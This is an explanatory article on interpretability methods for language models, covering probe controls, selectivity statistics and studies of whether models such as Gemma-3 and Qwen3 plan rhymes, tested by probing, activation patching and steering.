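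Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48 per cent on layer 1 and 97.31 per cent on layer 2. With another, the order reversed, at 97.38 and 97.48 per cent. The description lengths stayed clearly separated across five seeds.

The two measures can still rank layers differently. Selectivity is higher at layer 2, but the code for the real tags is shorter at layer 1. If a researcher subtracted the length of the real code from that of the control code, layer 2 would again rank higher, because the random labels were hardest to learn from that layer. Comparing layers through a control therefore remains a problem even when the unit is bits instead of accuracy.

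Description length would need some adjustment for future tokens. Many targets would be missing from the first few blocks, and the probe might give them extremely low probabilities. Encoding a token with a probability of one in a million takes 20 bits, compared with 15.6 bits under a uniform code over GPT-J's vocabulary, so rare tokens could account for much of the total. A short code would also not show whether the model or the probe made the prediction. If a probe quickly learns that "said" tends to follow names, the code will be short even if the model has not predicted "said".

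### How hard were the labels to predict?

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues give an example in which a probe does better on the target that shares less information with its input, X. The first target, Y₁, is always 0. The second, Y₂, equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. They draw X from a continuous range, which would make the mutual information between X and Y₂ infinite, but the example works if X is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely.

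A probe that reads X will always predict Y₁ correctly, although X holds no information about it. On Y₂, it can be right only half the time. But X and Y₂ share a good deal of information. When Y₂ is 0, it reveals nothing about X, and when it is any other number, it reveals X exactly. The mutual information is therefore half of X's entropy:

I(X; Y₂) = ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.66 bits

Subtracting a control score does not always correct the ranking. With fully shuffled targets, the best possible probes for Y₂ would score as follows:

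| Measure | Real targets | Shuffled targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Top-5 accuracy | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
| Log loss | 1.00 bit | 2.66 bits | 1.66 bits |

Selectivity in top-1 accuracy is zero for Y₂, as it is for Y₁. The probe can narrow Y₂ down to two possibilities, but this doesn't improve its best guess. Top-5 accuracy detects the relationship, and the difference in log loss equals the mutual information. The example is therefore a good reason to report log loss alongside accuracy, but a weaker argument against probes in general, because comparing the probe's loss with the entropy of the labels solves the problem.

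Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also object that rescaling a target can change V-information, the measure behind conditional probing. Suppose Y₁ is now X plus random noise, where X and the noise both have variance 1, and Y₂ is aY₁, where a is a nonzero constant. Y₁ and Y₂ have the same mutual information with X. But for linear predictors and squared error, V-information is the target's variance times R², the share of that variance the predictor explains. This is 2 × ½ = 1 for Y₁ and 2a² × ½ = a² for Y₂, so if a is 10, V-information is 100 times as large for Y₂.

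This objection applies to squared-error regression, such as when a probe predicts the numbers in a later hidden state, but not to probes that classify tokens, because tokens have no scale. In regression, researchers can avoid the problem by reporting R², which is ½ for both targets.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer to measure mutual information between compressed states instead of selectivity, but this measure also has limits. In their planning experiments, they compressed all the states of the prefix into one of 256 codes and each later state into one of 64, so the measured information can never exceed 6 bits, whatever the original states contained. For this reason, they compare values only within the same experimental setup.

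### How certain is a selectivity score?

Suppose a probe is 40 per cent accurate on the real task and 30 per cent accurate on the control, with 200 test examples. Selectivity is 0.10. If the errors in the two accuracies are independent, its standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.047

The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.09, so the interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.19. The probe might be anywhere from about 1 to 19 points better than the control.

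Researchers normally test both probes on the same examples, which allows a paired comparison. This depends only on the examples where one probe is right and the other is wrong. If the real probe alone is right on b examples and the control probe alone on c, the standard error for n examples is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the example, the real probe is right 80 times and the control probe 60 times. The margin depends on how often they are right together:

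| Both right | Only real probe right (b) | Only control probe right (c) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 56 | 36 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 0.11 |

The middle row matches the independent case. McNemar's test gives a p-value for such comparisons, which is the probability that fair coin flips would split the b + c examples at least as unevenly. The first row's split of 30 to 10 has a p-value of about 0.002.

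Ma and Rui used 200 test couplets to compare a probe that predicted the rhyme word from the line break with one that predicted it from the first token of the next line. They had not stored which examples each probe got right, so they could not calculate a paired interval. They describe their approximate interval as conservative, meaning too wide if anything. This is true if the two probes tend to succeed on the same couplets, which seems likely. That assumption is less safe for selectivity, which compares a real probe with a control probe, because the two probes' labels are unrelated.

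Larger test sets can also give less precise estimates than their size suggests. Ma and Rui's 21,000 predictions on general text gave a margin of only about 0.005, but they came from 200 text sequences, or about 105 predictions per sequence. Neighbouring predictions share most of their context, so the probe is likely to get them right or wrong together. If the correlation within a sequence were 0.05, the variance would be 1 + 104 × 0.05 = 6.2 times as large, and the margin about two and a half times as wide. Resampling whole sequences instead of single tokens would account for this correlation.

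None of these intervals covers the variation that comes from training the probe with a new random seed or drawing new random labels for the control task. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating both experiments several times.

Choosing the layer with the highest selectivity biases the estimate upward. Suppose two probes are each 30 per cent accurate at all of a model's 28 layers, so the true gap is zero. With 200 test examples and independent errors, the largest of the 28 measured gaps would average about 9 percentage points. Neighbouring layers in real models are similar, so the bias is usually smaller, but a confidence interval calculated only for the chosen layer does not account for it.

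Ma and Rui reported the largest gap across layers for each model, which can bias the result upward. The gap was 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, far more than this bias could explain. For the 1-billion-parameter version it was 0.11, which is harder to distinguish from a gap that was large in one layer by chance.

He et al. had a similar problem when they tried many output matrices on the same hidden states and reported the best result. They note that this result is an upper bound, because they chose the matrix after seeing its score. In a broader set of tests, they chose the matrix using a random half of the examples and reported its accuracy on the other half. Researchers can choose a probe's layer in the same way.

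Shuffled targets offer another solution. A researcher can train probes at every layer for each shuffle, record the best control score from any layer, and compare the real probe's best score with these. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real targets) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 20 shuffles of the targets, the p-value can never be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, even for a perfect probe. If the real targets had no relationship to the states, their score would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in a ranking with the shuffled scores, so it would come first one time in 21 by luck. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 shuffles. A researcher who tests 28 layers separately and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 28 needs at least 559.

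Twenty shuffles can still be enough to estimate average control accuracy, or to support a conclusion drawn from many tests together. He and colleagues, for example, compared the result for each of their 35 word categories with the 95th percentile of its control results. One category above that threshold would be weak evidence, because about two would be expected to exceed it by chance, but all 35 exceeded it by step 1,000 of training.

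## Does a probe that passes its controls show that the model uses the information?

A probe can pass every control and still decode something that has no effect on what the model writes. Controls test whether the probe gets its answer from the hidden state, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that later layers may never use a property a probe can decode. Researchers use interventions such as activation patching to find out whether they do. Ma and Rui used both probes and interventions on rhyming couplets. Their probes decoded information about the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in several models, but replacing that state changed the rhyme in only one of them.

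### Decoding the rhyme from the line break

Ma and Rui gave each model the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let it write the second line by greedy decoding. A model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." They then trained linear probes to predict "night" from the hidden state at an earlier position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the first lines, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and had up to 70 billion parameters.

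At offset 8 in general text, linear probes did no better than the token-frequency baseline. Probes at the line break predicted the second rhyme word far better, although that word is also about eight tokens away on average. Accuracy dropped at the next position, the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest accuracy gap between these two positions at any layer grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was clearly above zero in the largest models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

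A predictor that only read the text should not get worse with one more token, but the probe does get worse after the line break. The line-break state must therefore hold information about the rhyme in a form that a linear probe can decode more easily.

The comparison with general text is weaker evidence because it changes both the corpus and the kind of target. Words that end lines of verse are a much narrower set than tokens in general text, so they may be easier to guess. Both sets of probes also learned real labels, so the comparison is not a control task and does not show how much the couplet probes could memorise. This matters because the probe for the largest Gemma-3 model had about 1.4 billion weights and only 1,000 training couplets.

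### Could the probe find the rhyme by itself?

The line-break state might record only that the first line ended in "fright", or in the sound "-ight". The probe could then learn from its training couplets which words usually complete that rhyme. Ma and Rui acknowledge a similar possibility, that the line break passively collects information about the first rhyme word through attention, which moves information between positions. Their probes on the first rhyme word did best in early layers, which suggests that the word's identity already predicts the second rhyme word well.

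Researchers could test for this with a version of the within-token shuffle that exchanges the second rhyme words only among couplets whose first lines end in the same sound.

Suppose 100 couplets use the "-ight" rhyme, and their second lines end in "night" 40 times, "light" 30 times, "sight" 15 times, "bright" 10 times and "flight" 5 times. A probe that detects only the sound can always rank these words by frequency. Its top-1 accuracy is 40 per cent and its top-5 accuracy is 100 per cent on both the real and the shuffled targets. If the probe trained on the real targets has a top-1 accuracy of 55 per cent, the extra 15 points must come from information more specific than the sound.

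This test requires exact-word accuracy. Ma and Rui also report rhyme accuracy, which counts any rhyming word as correct, but shuffling within a family doesn't change any target's rhyme. Rhyme accuracy would therefore be about the same on the original and shuffled targets, even if the state clearly encoded the exact word.

Ma and Rui do not report a control that shuffles the targets within rhyme families, so their probes may be detecting little more than the sound of the first rhyme word. Even a gain over such a control would not prove that the model had chosen a word, because a probe could also learn that a first line about a dark forest makes "night" more likely than "light".

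### Replacing the line-break state

Ma and Rui used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the first rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced a hidden state in the "fright" prompt with the one from the same layer and position in the "fear" prompt, then let the model finish the couplet. The patch succeeded if the second line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear."

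Both words in a pair have similar meanings, so a change of subject is unlikely to explain a change of rhyme. As a check, the researchers also patched the first rhyme word with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence. These patches rarely, if ever, produced the new rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the first rhyme word worked well in the early layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30. Patching the line break became effective at about the same point, and its success rate peaked at 0.63 at layer 33 (95 per cent interval 0.48 to 0.78). The model probably copies information about the rhyme to the line break by around layer 30, and later positions then read it from there.

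The researchers traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. When they changed only the path from the first rhyme word through these heads to the line break, 57 per cent of completions used the new rhyme. Random sets of heads produced no new rhymes.

They also replaced the states at every layer of one position at once, which avoids having to choose a layer. These are the shares of completions that switched to the new rhyme:

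| Model | First rhyme word replaced (%) | Line break replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Gemma-3-12B is a clear case of a model encoding information without using it. Its probes were more accurate at the line break than at the next position, but replacing the line-break state never changed the rhyme in 100 completions. Replacing the first rhyme word changed the rhyme 90 per cent of the time, so the method can work on this model. The Qwen3-0.6B results are less informative because the same replacement changed the rhyme in only 1 per cent of completions.

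A model may still use the rhyme information at the line break even if patching it doesn't change the rhyme. The original rhyme word is still in the text, so later positions can attend to it directly. The copy at the line break could be a backup that matters only when the original is unavailable. To test this, researchers could block the second line from attending to the first rhyme word and then patch the line break. If the rhyme changed, that would show that the model can use the copy.

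A successful patch also does not show what the line-break state contains. It might hold a chosen word, such as "appear", or only the instruction to rhyme with "fear". Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so their result is consistent with both. They also note that the state may influence the rhyme only when researchers insert it.

### What five prompt pairs leave uncertain

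All the patching results come from the same five prompt pairs, with 20 sampled completions for each. Ma and Rui calculated their intervals by resampling whole pairs. Success rates at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 across the pairs.

With so few pairs, resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow. A t-interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating variation from five values, would run from roughly 0.39 to 0.87. Even its lower end is far above the other models' rates, so the difference between Gemma-3-27B and those models is more certain than Gemma-3-27B's exact success rate.

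The failures in other models are harder to generalise. If a share p of all couplets would respond to a line-break patch, the probability that none of five randomly chosen pairs would respond is

(1 − p)⁵

If a model relied on the line break for 45 per cent of couplets, the chance of five failures in a row would still be 5 per cent. Five failures therefore cannot rule out that a model relies on the line break for a large minority of couplets.

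Ma and Rui also ran a larger test using steering vectors. For each pair of rhymes, they subtracted the average state for one rhyme from the average state for the other, then added the difference to the model's state while it processed a new prompt. The test covered ten rhymes, with 20 new prompts for each pair they tried. Steering at the line break produced the intended rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

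Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found the same mismatch between encoding and use in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. He used pairs of four-line poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third line. The model's states at the following line break differed between the two poems, so they encoded something about that word. But replacing one poem's state with the other poem's at every layer produced the other poem's rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect a success rate of about 1.4 per cent.

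The patch did affect the start of the line. With the patch, the model began the line with the last word of the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without it. A line-break state can therefore influence the next token without controlling the rhyme several words later.

### Forward and backward planning

Even a patch that reliably changes a later word would not satisfy the definition of latent planning that Hanna and Ameisen propose. They require an internal representation of a future token or concept to have two effects:

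- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that token or concept at offset 2 or beyond.
- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

For example, a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent "Austin" at "Texas". If removing this representation stopped the model from writing "Austin", that would be evidence of forward planning. But the model could still choose "is" without using that representation, in which case it would not be planning backward.

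The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen3 models using transcoders, separate models that break down part of each layer's computation into features that are easier to interpret. They found features for words such as "accountant" before the article was written, even in some models that often chose the wrong article.

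When the researchers then set these features to zero, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Where a model had wrongly favoured "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. The changes had almost no effect when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common article and the models could choose it by default.

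Among the models studied with transcoders, only the 14-billion-parameter one correctly chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some of the same features but did less well. Representing the next noun therefore did not ensure that a model used that representation to choose the article.

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning. At the end of the first line, they weakened features for the original rhyme and strengthened features for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. Normally, they rhyme correctly about 60 per cent of the time.

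To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from second lines written with and without this steering, then had the model complete both kinds of line while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the lines written under steering did not seem to lead up to that rhyme any better than the others.

The proposed explanation is that the model usually retrieves the rhyme sound near the end of the second line, when features that signal an approaching line ending cause it to attend back to the first line. A probe at the end of the first line could decode that sound even though the model had not yet chosen a rhyming word.

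Hanna and Ameisen also repeated the experiment in which Dong and colleagues predicted the animal that would appear in a story. Their MLP probes on Llama 3 8B did about as well as the original ones, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) They then replaced the last token's state at every layer with the corresponding state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the new animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

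This is good evidence that the last token's state does not by itself control the choice of animal. But the patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the model could still draw on the original story's setting and characters. The information the probe found might be one of several copies that the model uses.

### Does planning begin at 1 billion parameters?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report implicit planning in all 23 models they tested, including some with only 1 billion parameters. They used steering vectors on models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each of ten rhyme families, they calculated the vectors from 85 lines and tested them on 20. To steer a model, they added a vector at one layer, either at the first line's last word or at the line break after it.

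Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, although the effect was weaker in the models that rhymed least reliably. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. These results agree closely with those of Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma 2 but found that Gemma 3 27B was the only one of their models to depend on the line break.

The two studies differ mainly in what they count as planning. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first line, so steering the model's state at that word from the "-ick" rhyme to the "-ain" rhyme is much like changing the word in the text. A model that chose its own rhyme only when it had to write it, by attending to that earlier word, would respond in the same way. Successful steering at this position therefore shows that the model uses the first rhyme word, but not that it has already planned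 the second.

A second test by Maar and colleagues gives better evidence of planning. They removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to supply a new last word. One model completed "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain" instead. The words "sun and" make "rain" likely even without the first line, so the model had prepared for its new rhyme.

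In every model, the new last word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than expected by chance. Steering usually gave similar results for the new rhyme. This is evidence of backward planning in small models, but some of the effect could come from subject matter. A first line that ends in "night" often leads to a second line about darkness, which can make another "-ight" word likely without planning. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, but a steering vector may also carry some of the meanings of the words used to calculate it.

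For Qwen3, the three studies reach different conclusions because they require different evidence:

| Study | Main evidence of planning | Result for couplets in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | Almost no effect at any size up to 32 billion parameters |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme features affect both the last word and the words that prepare for it | Effect on the last word in larger models, but little sign of preparation |
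| Maar and colleagues | Steering the end of the first line changes the rhyme and the words before it | Planning in every Qwen3 model they tested |

The two papers disagree about whether Qwen3 prepares for its rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme when it chose the last word. This steering may have been strong enough to hide any help from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had to rely on the second line alone. This makes their test more sensitive to small amounts of preparation.

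The preparation may also happen late in the line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four example couplets. These heads attended to the first rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line, but usually affected the next token only near the end of that line. A model could write "enduring" before selecting a rhyme, then choose "sun and" to prepare for "rain", which would be planning only a few tokens ahead.

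The abstract of *What's the plan?* describes implicit planning as universal. The evidence is stronger for preparing to use a particular sound than for choosing a particular word in advance. Steering the line break towards "night" or "light" changed the share of lines with the intended ending by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. This experiment used only one test prompt, but it suggests that the larger model's line-break state can carry information about the word itself.

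Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 27B does not depend on the line break alone. It still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the first rhyme word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. Patching the line break can redirect the model, but the model can also get the same information from the first rhyme word.

### Intervening on what the probe reads

Patching a whole state changes much more than the part a probe uses. In Gemma-3-27B, the line-break probe might detect one set of features while a different set controls the rhyme. Wang and colleagues describe a more specific test, which is to remove the directions a linear probe uses and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

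In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) demonstrated this problem with a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features the probe relied on with those that affected the model's answers, and found that only about 12 per cent overlapped. Removing the shared features changed up to 27 per cent of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random features. The probe therefore relied on some features that the model used and many that had little effect on its answers.

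Jung and colleagues used one of their linear probes for the next event in a story to steer models as they wrote new stories. They added the probe's direction for social events, meaning changes between characters, to the models' activations. In OLMo 3.1 32B, steering towards this direction at one of the higher strengths raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and steering away from it lowered the share by 24 points.

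Gemma 4 31B had the most accurate probes of the four models, but the same method failed on it. At higher strengths, steering in either direction reduced the share of social events and often made the text degenerate. This does not show that Gemma ignores the information its probe decodes, because an intervention that disrupts the writing is a poor test of what the model normally uses. Nor does the success with OLMo prove that the state at the end of one event determines the next, since the researchers added the direction at every token. (Nadaf's work on steering found the opposite mismatch, with answers that researchers could steer but the logit lens could not decode.)
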